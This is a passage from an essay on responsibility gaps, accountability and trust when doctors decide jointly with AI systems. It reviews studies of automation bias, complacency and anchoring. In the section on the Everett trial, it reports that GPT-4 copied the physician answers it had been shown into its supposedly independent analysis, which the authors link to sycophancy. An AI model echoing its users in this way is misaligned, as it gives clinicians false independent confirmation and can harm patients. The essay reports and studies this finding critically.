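People disagree partly because they use one name, "responsibility gap", for several problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, there may be nobody to blame, nobody able to explain the outcome to those it affects, no official able to explain it to the public, or nobody who accepts a duty to prevent the harm. Matthias argued mainly for a gap in culpability. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility. These gaps are the ones that should concern the smoker. Even if nobody was at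 fault, he can still reasonably expect someone to tell him what happened.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that someone involved in developing or using an AI system can make herself answerable for its harm by declaring that she is, much as she can bind herself with a promise. She is then obliged to explain what happened, and perhaps to apologise and take precautions against a repeat. She cannot make herself blameworthy in this way. Champagne and Tonkens had proposed that military commanders accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blaming a commander who is not at fault is inappropriate, and that one who is at fault deserves blame whatever she declared beforehand. A weakness of his own proposal is that nobody has to make such a declaration, so a patient could depend on the generosity of the hospital that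 harmed him.

In a later article, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm, whether or not they choose to be, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. This holds even if they did nothing wrong. The central example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to call this bad luck and walk away. The parents can demand an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best. A causal contribution is enough, so the engineers, testers, regulators and users behind an AI accident may all be answerable. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

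Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof, and someone who thinks the driver owes the parents only sympathy need not accept it. His account also covers only part of what Bovens means by accountability. The smoker would have a moral right to answers from a dozen people, each of whom could point to the others, but no forum with the power to question them all. Goetze thinks makers and users should not only give answers but also apologise for a system's mistakes and repair them, as parents do for a child. He also thinks they should replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain, which would rule out a good deal of accurate diagnostic software.

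Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, whoever decides has to sacrifice something that matters and carries a moral stain afterwards. People cope by denying the conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Handing it to a machine could be a less painful way of passing it on, if we accept that nobody is fully responsible. This argument has little bearing on the smoker's film, because whether he has cancer is a question of fact and a misreading spares nobody a moral conflict. It might apply if he and another patient both needed the last CT appointment of the day. Even then, the hospital could be asked to justify the rule its software used to choose between them.

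### When nobody can separate the contributions

Joint decisions make it harder to give an account even when it is clear who should give one. Suppose a doctor suspects that a smoker has cancer, and the AI system mentions a blood result that fits tuberculosis better. She asks a question that assumes tuberculosis, the system's next reply builds on her question, and the patient begins the wrong treatment. If the system had only made a recommendation, a tribunal could ask why she accepted it, but here there was no single recommendation to accept. Each step looked sensible given the one before, and she cannot say whether she would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

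A transcript would show who wrote what but not who influenced whom. The study by Everett and colleagues suggested that influence can run in both directions. The doctor may also have dropped an idea because of something the system wrote, and the transcript would not show this.

Kiener avoids part of this problem by distinguishing *partly causing an outcome* from *causing part of an outcome*. If two assassins each fire a bullet and it takes both to kill the victim, each has partly caused the whole death, not caused half of it. The smoker's diagnosis is also indivisible, so his doctor can be answerable for all of it without anyone calculating her share. She cannot excuse herself by saying that the system contributed too.

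A tribunal that wants to know how much blame she deserves gets less help. Suppose that she and the system both made mistakes, and that the tumour would have been noticed if either had got its part right. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, she bears more responsibility than if the system's mistake had been enough by itself, because the tumour would have been noticed without her mistake. But if causing something means supplying the force that produces it, she bears less, because her mistake supplied only part of what was needed. Kiener takes this conflict from the philosopher Sara Bernstein and concludes that the degree of responsibility depends on the theory of causation, but the duty to answer does not.

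That duty still requires the doctor to justify her conduct, and "we arrived at it together" is not a justification. But she may not need to know whether she or the system first suggested tuberculosis if she has examined the evidence and can defend the diagnosis herself. It therefore matters whether she checked the system's contributions before relying on them. If she took them on trust, she may only be able to repeat the system's reasons or offer a defence she put together afterwards.

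### The moral crumple zone

A forum that cannot separate what people and AI each contributed to a harm may blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which the public focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had abruptly returned control to them.

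In the interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients wanted a physician behind every decision, and physicians agreed that responsibility ultimately stays with them. But the physicians pointed out that they don't control how AI systems are designed or how they work. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

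*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to a tool, because a tool is incapable of ethical judgement. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the clinician must answer for everything, because the people who built, tested and bought the software are capable of ethical judgement too. Requiring her signature on every report ensures that someone is always named, which appears to close the responsibility gap. But if she had no time to read the film and no practical way to refuse, the requirement also makes her the crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance to prevent.

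### Meaningful human control

To avoid both failures, a forum needs a way to tell whether people really controlled a system. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call *meaningful human control*. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of control, which had also inspired Matthias, but reached a more hopeful conclusion.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises her own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to predict each output or approve it at the last moment, so the proposal avoids Matthias's second premise.

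Suppose a doctor must sign the software's "normal" report on a smoker without seeing the film. The patient's smoking history is a reason to order a CT scan anyway, but the software reads only the film and cannot respond to that history. If the doctor can only sign or delay the whole queue, the arrangement as a whole fails to track this reason, however accurately the software reads films. Letting her order the scan despite the report would improve tracking, although she still couldn't check the reading itself.

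Her signature does not satisfy the tracing condition either. She knows that she will have to answer for the report, but she doesn't know on which kinds of film the software fails. An engineer may know this and feel no responsibility for a patient in a distant hospital. The condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. A senior radiologist who tested the software on the hospital's own films, learned its weaknesses and approved its use could meet it, and should then answer for the decision to rely on the software's readings. The doctor who signed should answer for what was in her power, such as ordering the scan, reporting her doubts or refusing to sign.

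The two conditions don't specify how much understanding is enough, and a year of testing may not reveal a rare kind of failure. They also don't create a forum that can demand explanations. A tribunal with authority only over doctors can question the doctor who signed and the doctor who approved the software, but it cannot make the manufacturer explain why the software missed the tumour.

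## Whether joint decisions require more trust than other uses of AI

The claim that joint decisions need more trust in the algorithm starts from how many of its contributions a person may rely on. A doctor whose software marks a smoker's X-ray as normal has one output to accept or reject. If she reasons through the case with a language model, she may take from it a list of diagnoses, a reading of a blood result, a reason to drop one suspicion and an idea for the next test.

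McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, come closest to stating the claim. They write about teams in which a person and an AI system depend on each other and respond to each other over time, and they call trust "especially relevant" to such work. In teams of people, they note, trust limits the need for time-consuming monitoring. They don't set out a step-by-step argument, but one can reconstruct it from their remarks and those of other writers:

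1. In a joint decision, the person and the AI system each build on the other's unfinished work.
2. This multiplies the AI's contributions and mixes them with the person's own reasoning.
3. So the person can check fewer of them independently.
4. To act on unchecked material when an error could do harm is to trust.
5. So joint decisions need more trust in the AI than other uses of it do.

The first premise is close to the definition of a joint decision, though some cases fit it poorly. If a doctor writes a treatment plan and the software only lists objections, the software builds on her work, but she need not build on its. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, describe a scale that runs from complete independence to required interdependence, where the two members can do the task only together. They hold that a pair's place on this scale is critical to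 trust between person and machine. The argument should therefore apply most strongly where the doctor could not have reached a diagnosis alone.

The second premise doesn't require the machine to be a colleague. *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, describes a US military vision of intelligent machines as both tools and partners to their operators. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, avoid words like "partner" and "teammate" so that agency and accountability can remain exclusively human. They use "combination" instead, and describe it by features such as when person and machine each contribute and how much their knowledge overlaps. Contributions can mix in this way whether or not the machine is an agent.

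The step to the third premise relies on two limits. First, a doctor's time is limited, so the more the system contributes, the smaller the share she can check. Second, she can check a contribution independently only if she can compare it with something the system has not already influenced, which becomes harder as the system's ideas become part of her own understanding of the case.

Work in several fields supports the fourth premise. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that philosophers treat the absence of monitoring as essential to trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust mathematically as reduced monitoring in repeated dealings between two parties. In the model, a trusting player monitors its partner until it has established trust, then checks only from time to time. This saves resources but lets the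 partner exploit the gaps between checks.

However, people can also rely on a system without trusting it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust", crediting Loi and colleagues. The fourth premise is therefore true only of a doctor who is willing to go without the check. But her patient is exposed to the same errors if she relies on the system unwillingly, so the danger the argument identifies remains even without trust.

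### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows how the danger grows. Suppose the AI makes *n* contributions to a decision, each with a probability *e* of being wrong. The doctor checks a share *c* of them and detects a share *d* of the errors in those she checks. The expected number of errors is *n* × *e*, and she catches a share *c* × *d* of them, so

undetected errors = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

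In an example with hypothetical numbers, an AI makes 20 contributions to each decision, 2% of them are wrong, and a doctor catches 80% of the errors in those she checks. The AI makes 0.4 errors per decision on average. If the doctor checks everything, 0.08 errors remain, or about one error in every 12 or 13 decisions. If she has time to check only a quarter of the contributions, 0.32 remain, or about one in every three decisions.

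Mixing contributions does harm because it lowers *d*. If the system's view of the case has shaped hers so much that she detects only 40% of the errors she looks at, checking everything still leaves 0.24.

The formula weights all errors equally and is based on the assumption that the contributions she checks are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. An experienced doctor may be better at choosing which ones to check. If half of all the errors fall in the quarter she examines, she leaves 0.24 instead of 0.32. But the formula also doesn't account for errors that spread. A misread blood result early in a conversation could make the next ten suggestions wrong too.

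### A trial of shared diagnosis

The trial by Everett and colleagues offers some evidence on how contributions grow in number and become mixed. It ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used GPT-4, now an old model. The 70 physicians, 39 of them still training in their specialty, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it on a 19-point scale.

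Physicians averaged 85% with the AI as a first opinion, 82% with it as a second opinion and 75% without it, based on the second-opinion group's own first answers. The AI alone scored 87% in the results but 90% in the abstract, probably because the abstract rounds a median of 89.5%. The AI-alone score is based on only 30 answers.

The order of work made no significant difference to the overall score, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. The first-opinion group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. In the second-opinion group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. At least 96% of each group said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

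The system increased the number of contributions to each case. It offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, more than the physicians had to submit, along with reasons and a critique of the physician's answer. Physicians in the first-opinion group averaged ten and a half minutes per case, including reading it and writing their own answers. The trial did not record how many of the AI's suggestions they checked, so it supports the second premise better than the third.

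There is also evidence of mixing in an unexpected direction, from physician to AI. In the second-opinion group, the physician pasted the case and her answers into the system together, so GPT-4 received her answers before producing its supposedly independent analysis. After the trial, the researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and measured how often the AI's "independent" list contained all three diagnoses that a physician had first proposed. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

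Everett and colleagues connect this overlap to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can come from training on human ratings. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, and another language model judged whether the diagnoses matched. Still, the gap of 14 instances to one is hard to attribute to chance. Newer models may behave differently, and designers could avoid the problem with any model by having the AI answer before it sees the physician's answer.

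This finding extends the argument, whose third premise concerns whether the doctor can check the AI. She may also hope that the AI will check her. If its analysis relies on hers, she can trust its reasoning too much even when every fact in it is correct.

The physicians may have gained from working jointly with AI, not just from having it available. An earlier study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues used the same cases and found that an unmodified language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the difference. However, 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the Everett study, so greater experience could explain some of the difference.

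### Full automation

Full automation is a counterexample to the conclusion that joint decisions need more trust than other uses of AI, because nobody checks anything. If a system works through the same 20 steps unchecked, *c* is zero and all 0.4 expected errors remain, compared with 0.32 when a doctor checks a quarter of the steps, so the smoker is better off with some checking than with none.

A defender of the argument can reply that joint decisions change who has to trust the system. A doctor who never sees an automated diagnosis does not rely on it in her own reasoning, although the hospital trusts the system and a patient who knows about it may too. In a joint decision, the doctor herself has to trust the system, and she will also have to defend the result. This is a real difference in who trusts the system, but not in how much trust there is.

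The answer also depends on what one measures. An automated diagnosis is a single unchecked output, while the joint decision in the example has 15 unchecked outputs out of 20, which is a larger number but a smaller share. The smoker would care only about the chance of a harmful error, and by that measure full automation requires more trust if the steps are equally reliable.

People seem to treat letting an AI act as a bigger step than considering its ideas. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, unless the team had muted it beforehand. On others, the people gave their own answer, saw the agents' suggestions and then decided. Muted agents still made suggestions on these joint questions, so a team could use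 an agent's knowledge without letting it act alone. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents when they did than they would have by leaving them all active. A lost quiz point is a mild harm, but the tournament shows that working with an AI can require less trust than delegating to it.

Joint decisions may still need a kind of trust that is harder to justify. A manufacturer can test an automated product as it will run, as the developers of the retinal system IDx-DR did, but a joint diagnosis depends on what the doctor asks, what she mentions first and which replies she pursues. Testing GPT-4 alone would not have shown how its list changed after it saw a physician's answer. The hospital would have to test doctors and system together, and even then the next conversation might go differently.

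### The power to say no

The doctor in a joint decision can reject any of the system's suggestions, or the whole diagnosis, until she signs. This veto reduces the trust she needs only if she can tell when to use it, which requires a view of the case that didn't come from the system. If something the system wrote led her to drop lung cancer from her list after the fourth message, her final review may start from tuberculosis.

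Asking her to commit to a diagnosis before she sees any AI output would preserve an independent view, but she may not use it well. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a student support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on four of the 15. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others first had to make their own prediction. The odds of accepting the wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high among those who predicted first.

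Spillner and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that judging first reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who have already put effort into a case become more open to a second opinion. Their participants had nothing at stake and mostly lacked professional experience of the task, so a doctor might hold to her judgement more firmly. The two experiments suggest that a veto reduces the trust a joint decision needs by different amounts in different settings, and that a hospital cannot assume any reduction just because its system has a "reject" button.

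### Trustworthiness instead of trust

One might object that joint decisions require a trustworthy system and that the doctor's attitude is irrelevant. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* supports part of this. It argues that whether joint action is feasible depends on trustworthiness in context, including a team member's competence and willingness and factors outside the team. On this view, a hospital should ask whether the system is good enough for the task before asking how closely its doctors should work with it.

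According to the formula, a more trustworthy system can make up for less checking. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, a doctor who checks only a quarter of the contributions leaves 0.08 expected errors, the same number as when she checked everything with the less accurate system.

But it doesn't make trust unnecessary. Suppose a doctor refuses to depend on even an excellent system and verifies every suggestion from scratch. She could still learn from the suggestions that survive, but she would need at least as much time as if she had worked alone. The joint arrangement saves her effort only if she accepts some contributions without checking them. That requires her to trust the system, which is wise only if the system is trustworthy. McGrath and colleagues likewise say that the best level of trust depends on whether a person's expectations match what the system can do, and that it is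 not the highest level.

### Whether discussion exposes errors

A doctor can ask a language model why it ranked tuberculosis second, but she can't ask for reasons from a system that only outputs the label "normal". If discussion exposes mistakes, a joint decision might need less trust than a single recommendation. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a view of interdependence in which people must be able to observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Discussion clearly helps people observe and direct the machine.

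Everett and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 stated that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4°F. When a physician pointed this out, the system agreed and corrected itself. The discussion let her correct the mistake, but she found it by comparing the system's statement with the case notes. A physician who had not looked at the notes again would have had no reason to raise it.

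The system's behavior was harder to predict because the same written case could produce different suggestions for different physicians. In 10% of second-opinion cases, the system also left out the required comparison of the two analyses.

The quiz tournament offers some evidence that talking a problem through can produce new answers. Gor and colleagues found that teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the people nor the AI agents had it at first. But each agent only gave one answer with an explanation, so discussion among the human players may explain much of this result. Agreement from an agent could also do harm. When one of a team's two agents gave the same wrong answer the team had started with, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

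Spillner and colleagues cite a more optimistic claim from Li and colleagues, that arrangements in which person and AI act as peers are less prone to too much or too little trust. Each side makes a suggestion and the pair compares them, for example by how confident each side is. Comparing confidence helps only if the more confident side is more likely to be right. In the tournament, when people and AI disagreed, the AI agents' stated confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right. And if each side finishes its suggestion before the comparison, the claim doesn't cover joint decisions in which person and AI build on each other's unfinished work.

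The benefit of discussion also depends on which errors it exposes. The doctor in the earlier example checks a quarter of 20 contributions. If discussion makes her checks perfect, the expected number of undetected errors falls only from 0.32 to 0.30, because most errors are in the contributions she never examines. Discussion helps much more if it leads her to examine more of them or leads the system to correct itself. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that shows users the AI's intermediate steps, and found that precise decisions at those steps were critical to its success. Showing people more of the reasoning therefore gives them more opportunities to correct it, but also requires them to make more decisions correctly.

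### When less interaction works better

If an arrangement with less interaction gives better results, the additional trust is unnecessary. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compared arrangements in four medical studies in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025). In the first, 14 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. In the others, 44 medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

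| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician sees AI advice with the case | 84 | 82 | – | – |
| Clinician judges first, then sees advice | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Second clinician judges if the first and the AI disagree | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinician alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |

The arrangement with a second clinician, which Cabitza and colleagues call displacement, performed best in three of the four studies, although its lead on the spinal X-rays was not significant. One clinician judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the two match, the judgement stands. Otherwise, a second clinician judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer is used.

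Its success depends on independent errors, like the averaging of two estimates of a tumour's size. If each clinician is right with probability *H* and the AI with probability *A*, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right with probability

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*.

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first clinician is wrong and the second clinician sides with the AI. In the third, the AI is wrong and the second clinician sides with the first. The total is 87% for the MRI study, with *H* = 0.76 and *A* = 0.80. It is only 64% for the ECG study, with *H* = 0.54 and *A* = 0.70, because two of the three votes come from people who do little better than a coin toss. Those participants did far better when they saw the AI's advice along with the ECG.

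These results count less against joint decisions than they appear to. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the second-clinician arrangement by drawing at random on answers clinicians had already given, rather than testing it with real teams. The arrangement also requires more labour. In the MRI study, the first radiologist and the AI disagreed on 32% of scans, each of which would need a second radiologist, and the other arrangements might also have improved with an extra reader. The researchers tested immediate advice in only two studies, and it came first in one and second in the other.

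Most importantly, even the most interactive arrangement in the four studies was advisory use, in which the clinician and AI did not build on each other's reasoning. The studies therefore don't show that joint decisions do worse than the alternatives. They do show that a hospital can sometimes benefit from AI without asking any clinician to trust its output, because in the second-clinician arrangement the clinicians never see it. The hospital still has to trust the AI to some extent, because a case closes without further review whenever the AI and the first clinician make the same mistake.

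Voting also suits only some decisions. It works for deciding whether a scan is normal or abnormal. Planning how to investigate the smoker's cough requires someone to weigh his history, choose a test, and choose again when the result arrives. Two doctors and an AI could vote on each step, but someone would first have to propose the options.

### Whether people report more trust

So far, people in closer arrangements with AI mostly don't report more trust in it, though one might expect them to if joint decisions required more trust. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* found that the multi-step workflow did not affect users' trust in the AI. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the order of work had no direct effect on reported trust, which averaged 3.22 on a five-point scale. The order mattered only in combination with other factors. For example, among participants who saw explanations,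 those who judged first reported more trust (3.34) than those who saw the advice immediately (3.09).

Jain and colleagues found in their survey that some ways of dividing the work produced more trust and clearer roles than others, and they advise organisations to avoid designs that reduce trust. But the trust people report may only weakly predict what they would do. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between reported trust and how often a participant agreed with the AI, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

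Such surveys cannot refute the argument, because they measure how much trust people have, not how much a joint decision requires. They do suggest that people won't automatically trust AI more when they work more closely with it. A doctor who trusts the AI too little to decide jointly with it must check its suggestions more than she planned, stop working with it this way, or act on suggestions she doubts.

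### The version that survives

A joint decision requires more trust from the person deciding than a single recommendation she can check against her own view, to the extent that she cannot check the AI's contributions in the same way. Joint decisions do not require more trust than every other use of AI. Full automation can require more, and so can advisory use when a doctor accepts a recommendation without looking at the X-ray.

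Even this is conditional, because a doctor with few suggestions to consider and plenty of time could check them all and need little trust. A hospital could also choose an arrangement with less interaction where that works equally well. But in many joint decisions, people involve the AI to use more of its ideas than one person could work out or verify alone. A doctor who uses 20 suggestions about the smoker but has time to check only five depends on the system for the other 15, and she may later have to explain to him why she accepted one that was wrong.

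## How trust weakens the checking that accountability needs

A doctor can explain to the smoker why she accepted a wrong suggestion only if, at the time, she noticed that it might be wrong, judged it against the other evidence, and kept track of her reasons. Trust leads her to skip some checks and can make the others less effective. In the formula for undetected errors, it lowers both *c*, the share of contributions she checks, and *d*, the share of errors she detects in those contributions.

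Psychologists describe several ways in which this happens. They overlap, and most experiments cannot separate them cleanly, but they damage different parts of accountability.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if the software marks a harmless shadow as a tumour and she agrees, although the film suggests otherwise. She makes an error of omission if the software marks nothing and she therefore fails to act on a real tumour. The main harm is that she is less likely to notice the software's mistakes, because she has stopped looking for evidence of them.

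The best-known figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

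| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Sánchez warns against applying the figures to hospitals, because real systems err far less often and the readings had no consequences for patients. But the high rate of wrong suggestions could bias the result in either direction. Rare mistakes might be harder to catch, because they give radiologists fewer chances to become suspicious.

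*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study, found that experience had a stronger protective effect. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study cannot show that experts are immune.

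Errors of omission have received less attention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with errors, but the drop suggests that a missing alert can mislead as much as a false one. Omissions are also harder to account for afterwards, because a radiologist who missed a cancer may have nothing to say about the place where it was, whereas one who accepted a false alarm can point to the mark and explain why she believed it.

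Language models raise a further worry because they supply fluent arguments with their answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians resist such advice when it is wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could choose to consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could choose to consult recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

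Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained a planted error, so if the errors did no harm on the other cases, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about twice as large. The course evidently did not stop flawed advice from affecting these physicians, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

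Some of this may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The two still differ in accountability, because a tribunal can ask the human expert to defend the advice.

### Complacency after a long good record

Checking a reliable system is dull work. In the earlier example, 2% of an AI's contributions are wrong and a doctor catches 80% of the errors in those she checks, so only about one check in 63 turns up a mistake. She can reasonably think that most of her checking is wasted, and may check less as the months pass.

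Suppose she ends up checking one contribution in 20, and an update then raises the system's error rate from 2% to 10%. She now finds one error in every 250 contributions, compared with one in every 63 when she checked everything. The system makes errors five times as often, but she finds them less often than before, so it seems to her to have improved. Complacency therefore makes problems harder to notice and also hides that effect, because she no longer sees the errors that might restore her vigilance.

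Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises his own research, which supports the same conclusion. Systems that gave people direct answers, instead of helping them deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the guidance later became wrong, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His summary contains no figures, so readers cannot tell from it how strong these patterns were. He adds that time pressure and productivity targets can make such reliance rational for the individual official. This seems right, because an official whose office measures output by the number of files finished has little reason to reopen one that looks fine.

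Even a vigilant doctor may see too few cases to notice that a system is performing badly. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A clinician who gets alerts one patient at a time can see that many are false, but she cannot easily count the sepsis patients the system missed. The hospital could count them, and if nobody does, it would be unfair to ask the clinician alone to explain why the failure went on for so long.

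### The first answer as an anchor

People often start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads "tuberculosis" before she has thought about the smoker's cough may interpret everything else in light of that diagnosis. She may look at all the evidence and still give it the wrong weight.

An anchor can also determine which evidence a person collects. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with physicians recruited online. The patients, their disease and the AI system were all fictitious. Each physician treated 60 patients, 30 of whom the AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since both groups recovered at the same rates. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and then immediately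 learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless and the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others.

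Part of the explanation is that the labels affected what the physicians could learn. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to show how patients fare without the drug. This explains less in the second experiment, where the physicians left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated. Most of those patients recovered anyway, but the physicians still thought that the drug worked.

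Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the system. This could justify their first few decisions, but not ignoring 60 recorded outcomes in their final rating. The experiments had no group that saw the same labels without any mention of AI. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among the general public with labels that weren't attributed to AI, so labels may have this effect whatever their origin. People also often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, which would explain why even the "barely sensitive" group's rating was far above zero.

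In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability was detectably related to how often they gave the drug. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI will resist its influence.

### Doubting oneself instead of the machine

When a doctor and an AI system disagree about whether a film is normal, one of them must be wrong. The disagreement is a warning, but she can take it as a warning about herself. Suppose that she is right on 80% of films and believes the manufacturer's statement that the system is right on 96%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is then

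(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

The doctor would be reasonable to defer to the system. But if the system has broken down and is now right only half the time, the true probability that it is right when they disagree is 0.20, and she should keep her own answer in most of these cases. She can't tell from a single disagreement which situation she is in. If she still believes the old figure, she will keep concluding that the mistakes are hers.

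In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 people with more experience. They listened to each sound and saw it displayed as a graph. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but made it correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the graphs also came from different recordings than the sounds, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

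Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard each sound. The others classified the sound and rated their confidence first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Researchers call the second procedure *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think before they can rely on the AI.

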